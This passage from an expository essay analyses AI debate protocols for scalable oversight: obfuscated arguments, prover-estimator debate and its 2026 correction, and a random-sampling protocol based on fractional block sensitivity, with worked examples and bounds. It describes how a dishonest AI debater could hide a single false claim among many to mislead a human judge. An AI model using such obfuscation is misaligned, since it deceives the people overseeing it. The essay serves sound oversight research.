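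They also give a recipe from formal logic. Suppose Alice wants to defend a false statement *F*. She picks a statement *A* that is true with probability one half as far as anyone knows, and claims both "*A*" and "if *A*, then *F*". Exactly one of these is false. She then splits each claim in the same way, using two more uncertain statements, *B* and *C*:

1. If *B*, then *A*.
2. If statement 1 holds, then *A*.
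3. If *C*, then (if *A*, then *F*).
4. If statement 3 holds, then (if *A*, then *F*).

Together the four statements imply *F*, so at least one must be false. Which one it is depends on facts that neither debater knows:

| *A* | The other statement that matters | False statement |
|---|---|---|
| False | *B* is true | 1 |
| False | *B* is false | 2 |
| True | *C* is true | 3 |
| True | *C* is false | 4 |

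After ten rounds of splitting, Alice has 1,024 statements and only one is false. A judge who checks 100 of them at random misses the false one nine times out of ten.

### A number with two secret factors

Factoring is a standard example. A computer can quickly tell that a large number is not prime without finding any of its factors. If *x* is a prime above 2, then 2^(*x*−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *x*. For *x* = 15, 2¹⁴ is 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 4, so 15 isn't prime. The Miller-Rabin test refines this idea and works efficiently for numbers with hundreds of digits. Finding the factors is much harder if *x* is the product of two large random primes, and RSA encryption depends on this.

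Suppose Alice claims that such a product is prime. If it weren't, it would have a factor no larger than its square root, so she divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root into *q* intervals and says that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows from the Miller-Rabin test that she is wrong, but if *q* is 1,000 and the intervals all look equally likely, he has one chance in 1,000 of picking the one that contains a factor. Alice then divides that interval into another 1,000, and his chance of being right twice is one in a million. To do much better, he would have to factor the number, while Alice can make her argument without knowing the factors.

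Barnes and Christiano used two intervals, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) uses *q*. The example still works at the end of 2026. In October, Rousseau proved in *Deterministic Factoring in Time Nᵒ⁽¹⁾* (2026) that an algorithm without random choices can factor *N* in fewer steps than any fixed power of *N*, up to a constant. That is a large theoretical advance, but the number of steps may still grow faster than any polynomial in the number of digits. On November 25, The Defiant's *Aaronson Qualifies Unverified AI Factoring Rumors* (2026) found no public confirmation of a polynomial-time method. Six days later, Martin reported in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) that social media claims that RSA had been broken were false.

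Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular trick would fool a judge. Bob could explain that factoring is known to be hard, so his failure to find the factor proves little. The physics arguments had no comparable feature for a debater to point to. When a reader suggested debating whether an argument was obfuscated, Barnes replied that an expert may be suspicious only because an approach feels messy, which is hard to defend to a layperson.

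Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters run in polynomial time, the judge can trust debate only for problems in **MA**. This class is like NP, except that the algorithm checking the witness may use randomness and occasionally make errors. MA lies inside PSPACE, and most theorists believe it is much smaller. In practice, an argument would have to be either short enough to search for flaws or robust enough that it is wrong only if it has many flaws. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, includes a solution to obfuscated arguments among the things debate still needs before developers can rely on it.

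### A second oracle for what the machines know

In the model with a single oracle, a debater who queries it always gets an answer. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* adds a second oracle to represent the limits of the machines. The human oracle *H* answers as a person would. The debater oracle *D* represents the shortcuts that AI systems learn in training, which let them answer in one step some questions that a person would need more steps to answer. Either oracle can return "I don't know" instead of an answer. Whenever *H* answers a question, *D* gives the same answer, and *D* also answers some questions that *H* can't. A longer program that queries only *H* can reproduce each of *D*'s answers.

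Suppose a computation makes 1,000 queries to *D*, and justifying each answer takes 1,000 steps that a person can check. The full transcript would have a million steps. In a recursive debate, Alice writes out the 1,000 answers, Bob challenges one, and she writes out the 1,000 steps behind it. Bob then names one of those steps for the judge to check. Alice has written only 2,000 steps, and further levels of recursion would save even more.

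The method fails if *D* answers "I don't know" to all 1,000 queries. Alice can then invent the answers, and if only one is wrong, Bob can't tell which, because he has the same oracle. He would have to check the justification of every answer, which again takes the million steps.

The post suggests letting Bob test whether Alice can answer questions of that kind. In the factoring example, he can multiply two primes he chose and ask a fresh copy of Alice about intervals for the product. He knows the factors, so he can expose her if she bluffs. The planted problem has to look exactly like the real one, or Alice could admit ignorance only about the planted one.

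Bob can't always plant a solution. Suppose the question is whether there is a string *w* that hashes to all zeros when combined with a given *x*. To plant a solution, Bob would have to find such a pair, which is infeasible with a good hash function. But if the question gives a target hash along with *x*, instead of always requiring zeros, he can choose *x* and *w* first and then calculate the target from them. The post leaves open which problems allow this kind of test.

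### How far errors spread

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras took a different approach in 2025. In *prover-estimator debate*, Bob only has to estimate how likely each subclaim is to be true, rather than find the flaw, and Alice has to find an error in his estimates. If neither of them can locate the flaw in her argument, that now counts against her.

An honest Alice can win this game only if small errors in Bob's estimates for the subclaims can't add up to a large error about the main claim. The stability parameter ρ measures this. Let *z** be the correct answers to the subclaims and *z* a set of possibly wrong answers, drawn at random. With *M* as the aggregator, the agreed rule that combines the answers, a decomposition is *ρ-stable* if

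P[*M*(*z*) ≠ *M*(*z**)] ≤ ρ · max P[*z*ᵢ ≠ *z*ᵢ*]

for every joint distribution of *z*, where the maximum is over the subclaims. If each subclaim has at most a 1 percent chance of being wrong and ρ is 3, the main answer has at most a 3 percent chance of being wrong, even if the errors tend to occur together.

Suppose three subclaims are true and the aggregator is AND. If the answer to each is wrong 1 percent of the time and no two are ever wrong together, the main answer is wrong 3 percent of the time, so ρ is 3. For an AND of *q* true subclaims, ρ is *q*.

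If the aggregator is a majority vote, at least two of the three answers have to be wrong for the main answer to be wrong. In the worst case, each of the three pairs is wrong 0.5 percent of the time. Each subclaim is then wrong 1 percent of the time and the main answer 1.5 percent, so ρ is 1.5. The smallest valid ρ always equals the fractional block sensitivity, which a linear program can calculate.

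### Prover-estimator debate, step by step

The debate lasts *d* rounds, and the stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round. They are scaled so that the last stake is 1:

1. Alice says whether the main claim is true. Bob gives a probability that it is, and a trusted random draw turns his probability into a yes or no. If this matches Alice's answer, she gets a reward of 1/ρ^(*d*+1).
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right. She also splits the claim into *q* subclaims.
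3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims. They may depend on each other, so he can say, for example, that exactly one is false but that it could be any of them.
4. A random draw from Bob's probabilities gives an answer to each subclaim, and the aggregator combines them into 1 (true) or 0 (false) for the current claim. If Alice said "too low", she gets this result minus Bob's earlier probability, multiplied by the stake. If she said "too high", she gets the opposite amount, and if she said "about right", nothing.
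5. Alice picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim, and the next round begins at step 2.
6. After *d* rounds, Alice says in which direction Bob's probability for the last subclaim is wrong. The judge puts that subclaim to the oracle and scores her against its answer in the same way, with a stake of 1.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The judge needs to ask the oracle one question per debate. If the question refers to part of a longer proof, a copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate supplies that part, so Alice can't adapt the evidence to the question.

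### If Alice is honest

Suppose Alice truthfully claims that a contract requires notice of price changes. Her three subclaims, all true, are that clause 9, the schedule of definitions and a signed side letter each support this reading. The aggregator is a majority vote, so ρ is 1.5. With one round of splitting, the three stakes are 0.44, 0.67 and 1.

If Bob honestly gives every claim a probability of 1, Alice gets only the first reward of 0.44. If he gives the main claim a probability of only 0.4, she gets the first reward less often, but he is penalized for the lie later. If he then tells the truth about the subclaims, he contradicts his first estimate. If he instead stays consistent by saying that each subclaim has a 40 percent chance of being false, with two always false together, Alice can pick any subclaim and use the oracle to prove him wrong.

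| Bob's strategy | First reward | Consistency check | Oracle | Alice's average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest throughout | 0.44 | 0 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Lies, then tells the truth | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.58 |
| Lies consistently | 0.18 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.58 |

The same thing happens in longer debates. If Bob's estimate for a claim is off by *e*, he can keep his estimates consistent only if his estimate for at least one subclaim is off by *e*/ρ or more. But the stake in the next round is ρ times higher, so Alice can win at least as much there as in the current round. At the end, the oracle gives the answer, so Bob has no further claim to shift the error to. An honest Alice therefore gets at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) on average, however much computing power Bob has.

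Alice also has to know the true answer to every subclaim, a condition Brown-Cohen and colleagues call *provability*. Otherwise, she might not know which of Bob's estimates was wrong, or in which direction.

### If Alice is lying

In the factoring example, Alice falsely claims that a number is prime and divides the possible factors into ten intervals. Bob knows from the Miller-Rabin test that the number isn't prime, so he gives her claim a probability of 0, and she doesn't get the first reward. He then says that exactly one interval contains a factor and that each interval is equally likely to contain it. This is consistent with his first estimate, so she gains nothing from the consistency check.

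Alice now has to pick an interval, and Bob has put the probability that it contains no factor at 0.9. Suppose she says this is too low and the debate goes straight to the oracle. Over many such numbers, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time, so her average gain is zero. It is also zero if she says "too high". She could gain on average only if she knew more than Bob about where the factor is.

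The general proof relies on *indistinguishability*. Bob's probabilities can be wrong as long as Alice can't tell them from the truth. Suppose she sees a claim, its subclaims, Bob's probabilities and a set of answers. The answers are either the true ones or drawn at random from those probabilities. If the average result of every test based on her own strategy differs by less than δ between the two cases, she can gain very little by disputing his estimates.

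To show that such probabilities exist, the proof starts with an arbitrary set and looks for a test that distinguishes them from the truth. It adjusts the probabilities to fool that test, and repeats this until no such test is left. A standard theorem about online gradient descent, the method used here, limits the number of adjustments to about 2^*q*/δ². Bob's final strategy consists of these adjustments, so he can carry it out by running Alice's strategy many times.

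The two halves of the theorem are:

- **Completeness:** if Alice knows the answers to all subclaims and every split is ρ-stable, she can expect at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) by being honest, whatever Bob does.
- **Soundness:** for every strategy of Alice's, some strategy for Bob limits her average reward to *P*/ρ^(*d*+1) + η, where *P* is the share of questions she answers correctly and η is a margin that shrinks as Bob does more work.

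If η is small enough, Alice gets the most reward by answering correctly. Soundness doesn't require stability or provability, so a dishonest Alice can't gain by choosing a fragile argument or subclaims that nobody can answer.

### The cost of Bob's estimates

Bob's strategy needs a circuit of size O(*q* · 2^(3*q*) · *n* · *d*²/η²), where *n* is the length of the input and each gate may run Alice's strategy once. The size is exponential in *q* because Bob has to track a probability for each of the 2^*q* combinations of answers to *q* subclaims. Going from three subclaims per round to ten makes the bound about seven million times larger, so *q* has to stay small.

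The bound is high even with three subclaims per round. With ρ = 1.5, five rounds and a 1,000-bit input, Alice gets at least 0.088 by being honest and loses about 0.009 by lying on a tenth of the questions, so η has to be smaller than that loss. With η = 0.005 and the hidden constant left out, the formula gives about 1.5 trillion gates. The full argument would have only 3⁵ = 243 final subclaims, which a lawyer could check in about 40 hours.

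Much deeper arguments make the comparison more favorable, but slowly. Each extra round triples the number of final subclaims. It also divides Alice's reward for honesty by 1.5, so η has to shrink by the same factor, and it increases the *d*² in the formula. A sixth round multiplies Bob's work by about 3.2, so the comparison gets slightly worse at first. From the eighth round on, his work grows by a factor of less than three per round, and that factor gradually falls towards 2.25. These figures come from the formula, which is a proven upper limit, so a trained system may find good estimates with far less work.

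The proof also doesn't give developers a way to construct Bob. Each adjustment requires comparing his probabilities with the true answers, which would take exponential time to compute, so training has to find the strategy.

The theorem lets Bob use Alice's abilities. Irving was asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. He replied, in the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), that the two should be the same model or similar ones. He thinks Alice shouldn't be able to hide things from a similar Bob who can see her reasoning or context. If Alice were a stronger or very different model, he would expect her to find arguments that Bob couldn't defend against.

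### The correction of July 2026

The main theorem in the paper's first version, from June 2025, was wrong. That version defined stability by the *conditional* probability of each answer, given the answers before it. The July 2026 revision uses the *marginal* (overall) probability of each answer, and the definition and formulas above follow the revision.

The three subclaims about the contract, which are not an example from the paper, show the difference. Under the old definition, with a limit of 10 percentage points, Bob could be wrong about each subclaim by at most that much, whatever the answers to the others. In the worst case, each subclaim then has an independent 10 percent chance of being false. Two or more are false only 2.8 percent of the time, so the vote appears to reduce the error.

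But Bob can link his errors by saying that all three subclaims are true with probability 85 percent, and that each of the three pairs is false with probability 5 percent. Each subclaim still has an overall 10 percent chance of being false, but now the vote goes wrong 15 percent of the time. The old definition left out this strategy because, once one subclaim is false, Bob gives each of the others a 50 percent chance of being false too.

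The old theorem assumed that ρ is below 1, meaning that errors shrink as they move up to the main claim. Under the new definition, ρ is at least 1 whenever wrong answers can change the result, because Bob can make all the necessary errors occur together. Errors can therefore grow from level to level, and the rising stakes compensate for this growth.

### Does stability exclude too much?

In June 2025, Barnes praised the paper's technical work but objected that stability is a strong requirement. Under the first version's definition, the error in a claim had to be smaller than the largest error in its subclaims. She pointed out that this rules out any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be right. She also said the protocol didn't solve the examples in the original post on obfuscated arguments.

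Her objection still applies after the correction, but in a different form. A claim that needs all *q* of its subclaims to be true is now allowed, with ρ = *q*. But an honest Alice is then guaranteed only 1/*q*^(*d*+1), while a Bob who picks subclaims at random finds a single flaw with probability 1/*q*^*d*. The formulas for completeness and stability therefore imply that the guarantee for such arguments is no better than that of random checking.

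Brown-Cohen and Irving reply that stability is needed for usefulness but not for safety. If a true claim has no stable argument, Alice may be unable to defend it, and developers would then lose a correct answer. A false claim still earns her nothing on average. Developers should also be able to notice the failure, because her average reward would fall below the known value for honest play.

This reply is correct about the theorem, but it doesn't settle Barnes's point. She had always regarded obfuscation as a problem of completeness, since a judge can easily avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated. She asked how the judge could accept honest arguments that look the same as obfuscated ones. The 2023 transcript protocol is enough for some of them. For example, a run of the Miller-Rabin test is fragile, but it is short enough for Alice to write out in full and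 for Bob to check. Arguments that are both fragile and too long to write down remain difficult.

How often those cases occur is an empirical question. Barnes thinks the honest debaters in her experiments might have found more stable arguments by relying more on independent lines of evidence. She also mentions Christiano's counterexample of a model that learns to translate a language without seeing any translations. The model may interpret a sentence correctly because of countless patterns in its training data, but have no compact argument to offer a judge.

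Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that Alice can make an argument stable by supporting each claim with several pieces of evidence and taking a majority vote. For a large program, the evidence might be a set of overlapping tests, so that the verdict on the code doesn't depend on any single test. Safety then depends on the assumption that the pieces of evidence are independent. If two memos repeat a mistake from a third, all three agree and the vote is wrong. The protocol can't detect this, and asking the oracle about each memo doesn't reveal it either, so someone has to know where the memos came from.

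### Averages, leaders and followers

The soundness bound and the promise that training will favor honesty hold only on average over a distribution of questions. Alice may win with a false answer to a particular question, as long as lying doesn't benefit her on average. A user who cares about one contract therefore gets a weaker assurance than in the 2023 protocols, where the honest side has at least a fixed chance of winning each debate.

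The theorem describes a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which a leader (Alice) commits to a strategy and a follower (Bob) then chooses the best response. Alice has to lead because the proof constructs Bob's strategy by running hers repeatedly. If the conditions for completeness hold on almost all questions and Bob's margin η is small enough, Alice answers nearly all questions correctly in every such equilibrium.

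Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always learns against an opponent who has adapted to her. If the two learn at the same pace, Alice may be rewarded for lies that Bob hasn't yet learned to answer. Li and colleagues later removed both restrictions for the same class of stable problems, with a protocol in which honesty is the best strategy on every question, whatever the opponent does.

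## How sensitive may an argument be to a single piece of evidence?

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a protocol in which Bob picks a subclaim of Alice's argument at random, with weights that he calculates from the argument's structure. This is easier than his job in prover-estimator debate, because he doesn't have to find the flaw in the argument or estimate how likely each subclaim is to be true. A few random picks will probably hit a false subclaim if it takes many of them to produce a false conclusion, but will probably miss if one false subclaim in a hundred is enough.

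### Ninety-nine papers

In Li and colleagues' example, an AI agent has carried out a social science study, and Alice claims that one of its statistical assumptions is justified. The parties have agreed to accept her claim if most of the published papers on the subject are correct and support it. If there are 99 papers, 50 are enough.

Alice says that 66 of the entries support the claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 entries are false. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, his chance of picking a false entry is at least 17/66, or about 26 percent. With 16 independent picks, his chance of picking at least one false entry is over 99 percent.

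If Alice says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single false entry in her list can overturn it. Checking one entry at random finds the false one 2 percent of the time, and Bob has to check all 50 to be sure that none is false.

The stability parameter ρ from prover-estimator debate is the reciprocal of Bob's worst-case chance. If Alice says *s* papers support the claim, ρ is *s*/(*s* − 49).

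| Papers Alice says support the claim | False entries needed to overturn it | Bob's chance per pick | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 1.98 |
| 80 | 31 | 39% | 2.58 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.88 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 9.17 |
| 51 | 2 | 4% | 25.5 |
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |

### The linear program behind ρ

Fractional block sensitivity extends this calculation to any aggregator *f*. A set *B* of subclaims is a *sensitive block* if changing all of Alice's answers in *B*, and no others, changes the result. In the vote with 66 supporting papers, any 17 of the 66 form a sensitive block. Now give each sensitive block a weight *w*_B of zero or more, such that the blocks containing any one subclaim have a total weight of at most 1. The fractional block sensitivity at Alice's answers *z* is the largest total weight that these rules allow:

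fbs_z(*f*) = max Σ_B *w*_B, where Σ_{B∋i} *w*_B ≤ 1 for every subclaim *i*.

To prove that this number is the smallest valid ρ, Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat a random set of errors as a set of weights:

- Suppose each answer is wrong with probability at most ε. Take the probability that exactly the answers in *B* are wrong, and divide it by ε. The resulting weights obey the rules, so their total over all sensitive blocks is at most fbs. The result is therefore wrong with probability at most fbs · ε.
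- Now draw one sensitive block with probability proportional to the best weights, and make exactly its answers wrong. The result is always wrong, yet each answer is wrong with probability at most 1/fbs. No ρ smaller than fbs allows for this.

Bob gets his sampling weights from the *dual* program, which puts weights on the subclaims instead of the blocks. It gives each subclaim a weight *t*ᵢ ≥ 0 and minimizes the sum of these weights, while requiring every sensitive block to contain a total weight of at least 1. The two programs have the same optimal value by a standard theorem. In the example, a weight of 1/17 on each of the 66 papers meets the condition and totals 66/17. Spreading weight equally over all blocks of 17 also gives a total of 66/17, so both solutions are optimal.

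Bob picks subclaim *i* with probability *t*ᵢ/ρ, where *t*ᵢ is the subclaim's weight and ρ is the sum of all the weights. The weights in each sensitive block sum to at least 1, so he picks a subclaim from any given sensitive block with probability at least 1/ρ.

The best weights are often unequal. Suppose the claim needs a majority of the papers and one particular dataset to be sound. The dataset then gets a weight of 1 and each of the 66 papers gets 1/17, so ρ is 4.88. Bob checks the dataset about 20 percent of the time and a random paper otherwise. If 17 papers are false, his chance of hitting one of them is also about 20 percent. If he picked evenly among the 67 entries, he would check the dataset only 1.5 percent of the time. For the ε-robust computations of Chen and colleagues, equal weights are good enough, and ρ is at most 1/ε.

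The measure comes from the study of how many bits of an input an algorithm must read. Kulkarni and Tal (2013), in *On Fractional Block Sensitivity*, describe it as a relaxed version of *block sensitivity*, the largest number of sensitive blocks that don't overlap. In the example, the 66 papers can be divided into only three separate blocks of 17, with 15 papers left over. Fractional weights raise the figure from 3 to 3.88. A judge who wants complete certainty needs a different measure, *certificate complexity*, which is 50 here because it takes 50 confirmed papers to guarantee a majority.

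Aaronson, in *Quantum Certificate Complexity*, earlier asked how many random checks are needed to reject a false conclusion at least half the time while always accepting a true one. Kulkarni and Tal report that this number equals fractional block sensitivity up to a constant factor. For the 66 papers, three checks are enough.

### One source, any source or every source

An argument that depends on a single source has a ρ of 1, the lowest possible value for an argument that can fail. The judge checks that source and knows the answer. A claim that needs support from only one of 99 sources also has a ρ of 1 if Alice says they all support it, because the claim is false only if she is lying about all 99. An AND over 99 subclaims that Alice says are true is at the other extreme, with a ρ of 99, because each subclaim is a sensitive block by itself. An argument is hard to check when it could fail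 at many separate points, and ρ measures this better than it measures the strength of the evidence.

How hard a question is to settle can depend on which answer Alice defends. If she says that all 2,000 clauses of a contract pass, ρ is 2,000. If she says that the contract is unsound because clause 212 fails, though all the others pass, ρ is 1 and one query settles it.

Extra sources may leave ρ unchanged. Suppose an argument needs three premises, and Alice cites two sources for each, either of which is enough. The argument fails only if both sources for some premise are false. There are three such pairs, so ρ is 3, the same as with one source per premise. The second source helps if errors are independent, but ρ allows for the worst case, in which both sources are wrong together. These examples follow from the definition, but only the AND example is in the paper.

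### The protocol

The parties agree in advance on an aggregator, a depth *d* and a limit ρ. Alice starts by answering the main question, and each round then goes as follows:

1. Alice splits the current claim into *q* subclaims and answers each one. She loses at once if the aggregator, applied to these answers, contradicts her answer to the current claim.
2. Bob solves the dual program for the aggregator at Alice's answers. If the result is above ρ, her argument is too sensitive and she loses at once.
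3. Otherwise, Bob uses the weights to pick a subclaim at random, and it becomes the current claim.

After *d* rounds, the judge puts the last subclaim to the oracle. Alice wins if her answer matches the oracle's, and otherwise Bob wins.

Bob tests the sensitivity of Alice's answers rather than the true ones, so he doesn't need to know which are false. Li and colleagues contrast this with the proof that debate can settle PSPACE problems, in which Bob has to identify a false subclaim every time. In the factoring example, Alice's claim that none of ten intervals contains a factor is an AND over ten subclaims. With a sensitivity limit of 4, she loses immediately, even though neither debater knows where the factor is. With a limit of 10, Bob picks an interval at random and has at least a one in ten chance of finding a false subclaim.

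A dishonest Bob might object to an argument that is within the limit, but anyone can check his objection by repeating the calculation, since the aggregator and the answers are public. An honest Bob could support his objection by listing sensitive blocks with a total weight above ρ. For the vote with 50 supporting papers, he would list those 50 papers. The calculation is easy for a vote, but in general there may be up to 2^*q* − 1 sensitive blocks, so a complicated aggregator is practical only with few subclaims.

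The protocol also depends on the split being valid, meaning that correct answers to the subclaims settle the claim. In the example, someone has to accept that a majority of published papers is the right standard. Li and colleagues assume that people can easily check whether a split is valid, and they let the aggregator reject one that is hard to check. Their query counts don't include the effort of checking.

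### The chance of catching a lie

Li and colleagues prove that if Alice's answer to the main question is false, she loses a run of the protocol with probability at least ρ^(−*d*), whatever her strategy. Suppose her answer to the current claim is false and she passes both tests. Let *B* be the set of subclaims she answered wrongly.

- *B* can't be empty. If all her answers were correct, the aggregator would give the true answer to the current claim, and hers is false.
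- *B* is a sensitive block, because correcting exactly those answers changes the result from false to true.
- Bob therefore picks a subclaim in *B* with probability at least 1/ρ, and Alice again has to defend a false answer.

The same reasoning applies in every round, so after *d* rounds the probability that she has lost or is still defending a false answer is at least ρ^(−*d*). The oracle contradicts any remaining false answer.

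With ρ = 4 and three rounds, one run catches a lie with probability at least 1/64. Running the protocol 293 times raises this to 99 percent. If every claim splits into 99 subclaims, the full tree has 99³ = 970,299 final questions. At ten minutes per question, the 293 queries, one per run, would take about 49 hours, and the full tree would take over 160,000 hours. A judge who wanted certainty could stop each vote after confirming 50 of the 99 subclaims, but would still have to ask 50³ = 125,000 questions.

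In general, 99 percent confidence takes about 4.6 · ρ^*d* runs, so the sensitivity a judge can tolerate depends heavily on the argument's depth. In the table, the judge is limited to 1,000 runs, and every split is a vote over 99 papers or other subclaims.

| Rounds | Highest affordable ρ | Subclaims out of 99 that must support each claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 217 | 50 |
| 2 | 14.7 | 53 |
| 3 | 6.0 | 59 |
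| 5 | 2.9 | 75 |
| 7 | 2.2 | 92 |

With eight or more rounds, even unanimous votes are too sensitive for this budget. Narrow majorities are therefore acceptable only in shallow arguments.

An honest Alice wins every run if she can find splits within the limit, she can answer every subclaim, and her answers match the oracle's. In the example, she has to answer 297 subclaims per run. If she wrongly predicts the oracle's final answer once in 1,000 runs, she will lose at least one of the 293 runs about a quarter of the time.

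### Why no protocol can do much better

Li and colleagues also prove a lower bound that holds even when Bob is honest and he and the judge act as a single checker who sees the whole tree at once. The checker can talk to Alice without limit and choose each oracle query based on earlier answers.

Suppose every split in the tree has a sensitivity of at least ρ at the true answers, and the checker makes *m* queries. The theorem says that there is a second oracle that reverses the truth of the main claim but changes the checker's probability of accepting it by at most *m*/ρ^*d*. A checker who is wrong with probability at most ε under either oracle therefore needs

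*m* ≥ (1 − 2ε) · ρ^*d*

queries. With ρ = 4, three rounds and an error of 1 percent, this comes to 63. The protocol needs 293, which is less than five times as many, and this ratio barely changes as ρ or the depth grows.

The proof looks for a set of final answers that would reverse the conclusion but that the checker is unlikely to query. With a single split, the proof draws a sensitive block at random, using the best weights from the first linear program. Each subclaim is in the block with probability at most 1/ρ, so a checker making *m* queries makes at most *m*/ρ of them inside the block on average. Some fixed block must therefore receive at most *m*/ρ queries on average. In a deeper tree, the proof chooses such a block at the top, then one below each subclaim in that block, and so on down, which gives a factor of 1/ρ per level. If the oracle's answers change only on the resulting set,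 and Alice behaves exactly as before, the checker sees no difference without querying that set.

Questioning Alice alone over many rounds doesn't help either. Aaronson describes an older result by Raz and colleagues showing that this saves no queries compared with one message from her.

The factor ρ^*d* was already known. Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan (2013), in *Composition limits and separating examples for some Boolean function complexity measures*, and Tal, working independently, studied functions whose inputs are the outputs of other functions. The fractional block sensitivity of such a nested function is at most the product of the values at each level, and under fairly general conditions it equals that product. Ordinary block sensitivity can grow faster. Gilmer and colleagues discuss a function of six variables that has a block sensitivity of 4 on every input, but when the function is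 repeatedly nested in itself, its block sensitivity grows by a factor that approaches 4.5 per level. An earlier argument had wrongly assumed that this factor was 4.

Li and colleagues call their protocol *instance optimal* because their lower bound applies to each individual tree, whereas an ordinary lower bound might show only that some claims are hard to check. If an argument has a sensitivity of ρ at every split, checking it takes on the order of ρ^*d* queries, whatever the rules of debate. The theorem takes the tree as given. Another way of splitting the same claim may be less sensitive, and it is Alice's job to find one.

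The bound rests on two assumptions:

- **The final questions are all different.** If the 99 subclaims of an AND all lead to the same question, a single query settles them. An argument that cites one page many times can therefore be much easier to check than its tree suggests.
- **The oracle is a black box.** The checker can learn an answer only by asking for it, so the bound may not hold if the answers follow a known pattern.

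The bound also counts Bob's queries together with the judge's, so it doesn't contradict doubly-efficient debate, where the judge makes one query but Bob works through all *q*^*d* final questions himself. Li and colleagues consider Bob's task infeasible in most cases.

The two methods could probably be combined, although the paper doesn't describe this. Bob would play all 293 runs against Alice and compare each of her final answers with his prediction of the oracle's answer. He would then send the judge one answer that he thinks is false. If Alice's main claim is false, there is a 99 percent chance that at least one run ends in a false answer, and Bob will recognize it if his predictions are accurate. If she is honest, the oracle confirms whichever answer he sends. The machines would still do work proportional to ρ^*d*, but a person would only have to answer one question.

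### Compared with prover-estimator debate

Both protocols work for the same arguments, but the October protocol has stronger guarantees.

| | Prover-estimator debate | Li and colleagues' protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's task | Give probabilities that Alice can't tell from the truth | Solve a linear program and pick at random |
| Protection against false answers | On average over many questions | On every question |
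| Type of equilibrium | Stackelberg: Alice leads and Bob adapts to her | Dominant strategy: each side can play honestly without knowing the other's strategy |
| Alice's result if her argument is too sensitive | A low reward on average | Immediate loss |

In the July 2026 revision of the paper on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote that they believed an average-case analysis was necessary. The October protocol avoids this analysis because Bob no longer has to produce convincing probabilities, which the earlier proof could guarantee only on average. His strategy is also explicit, so he can carry it out without first learning how Alice behaves. A vote over 99 papers is now practical, whereas the earlier bound on Bob's work contains the factor 2^(3*q*), which is more than 10⁸⁹ for 99 subclaims.

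Picking a subclaim at random is not quite dominant for Bob, because if he knows which subclaim is false, he does better in a single run by choosing it. Random picking is nearly as good only after enough runs, when it wins almost every time Alice is wrong.

Li and colleagues expect training to be much more stable when honesty is a dominant strategy, because neither side has to keep adapting to the other. This is plausible, but their theorems don't cover training. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who have to learn how the judge decides from its verdicts. In some of the paper's examples, opposing debaters never learn the right answers, while cooperating debaters learn them after a fixed number of mistakes.

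The training signal may also be weak. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, a lying Alice may win 63 of 64 runs, so a single run gives little evidence about whether she was honest. Prover-estimator debate has a similar problem, because its reward for honesty shrinks at about the same rate.

### Arguments in which every step matters

The sensitivity test excludes long proofs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues split the record of a computation as in the halving game, so each round is an AND over two subclaims and ρ is 2, well within the limit of 4 used above. But a record of a million steps takes 20 rounds. Random checking would then need about 4.8 million runs to reach 99 percent confidence, so reading the whole record would be quicker.

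Wider splits don't help either. Developers can set ρ to 99 and let Alice argue that all 99 subclaims are true, but checking three rounds would then take about 4.5 million runs for a tree with only 970,299 final questions. Li and colleagues describe the choice of ρ as a trade-off between allowing sensitive arguments and limiting the computing time to check them.

They see the restriction as natural because, when each step of an argument depends on imprecise human judgement, one should distrust a conclusion that a single wrong step would overturn. This is persuasive for the literature survey, where a result of 50 papers to 49 would convince hardly anyone. It is less persuasive for a mathematical proof, because depending on every step does not make a proof less convincing.

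Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having the debaters write mathematical subclaims as formal proofs in Lean and using debate only for claims based on uncertain evidence. They call it an optimistic hope that all relevant problems fall into one of these two classes.

The contract doesn't fit neatly into either class. Lean can't check whether a clause does what the parties agreed, because that is a matter of judgement, yet one bad clause spoils the contract. The transcript protocol can still handle 2,000 clauses, but for an argument of the same form that is too long to write out, the lower bound rules out using random checks as a shortcut. Li and colleagues leave open whether Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice could help, perhaps by exploiting the limits on what she can compute.

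## What do the guarantees say if the oracle is wrong?

The theorems guarantee that the verdict follows from the oracle's answers, not that those answers are correct. If most lawyers misread clause 212 and Bob reads it correctly, he loses the debate about it. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) points out that formal work on debate treats human judgements as correct by definition.

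Irving divides the safety of debate into two questions. The first is whether a full review, which follows every branch of the argument, would produce a safe result, even if that result were slightly perturbed. The second is whether training by debate leads to such a result. The theorems address only the second question, so they don't cover the case where systematic human bias makes the full review itself go wrong.

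The harm an error does depends on its kind. Raters may make random mistakes, give completely wrong answers to a few questions, share a mistake, or be steered by a debater.

### Random slips

If each rater independently gives the opposite of their considered answer 2 percent of the time, the probability of a "yes" to any question changes by at most two percentage points. More generally, if every answer probability is off by at most δ, the Lipschitz condition implies that a procedure's output probability changes by less than *K*δ.

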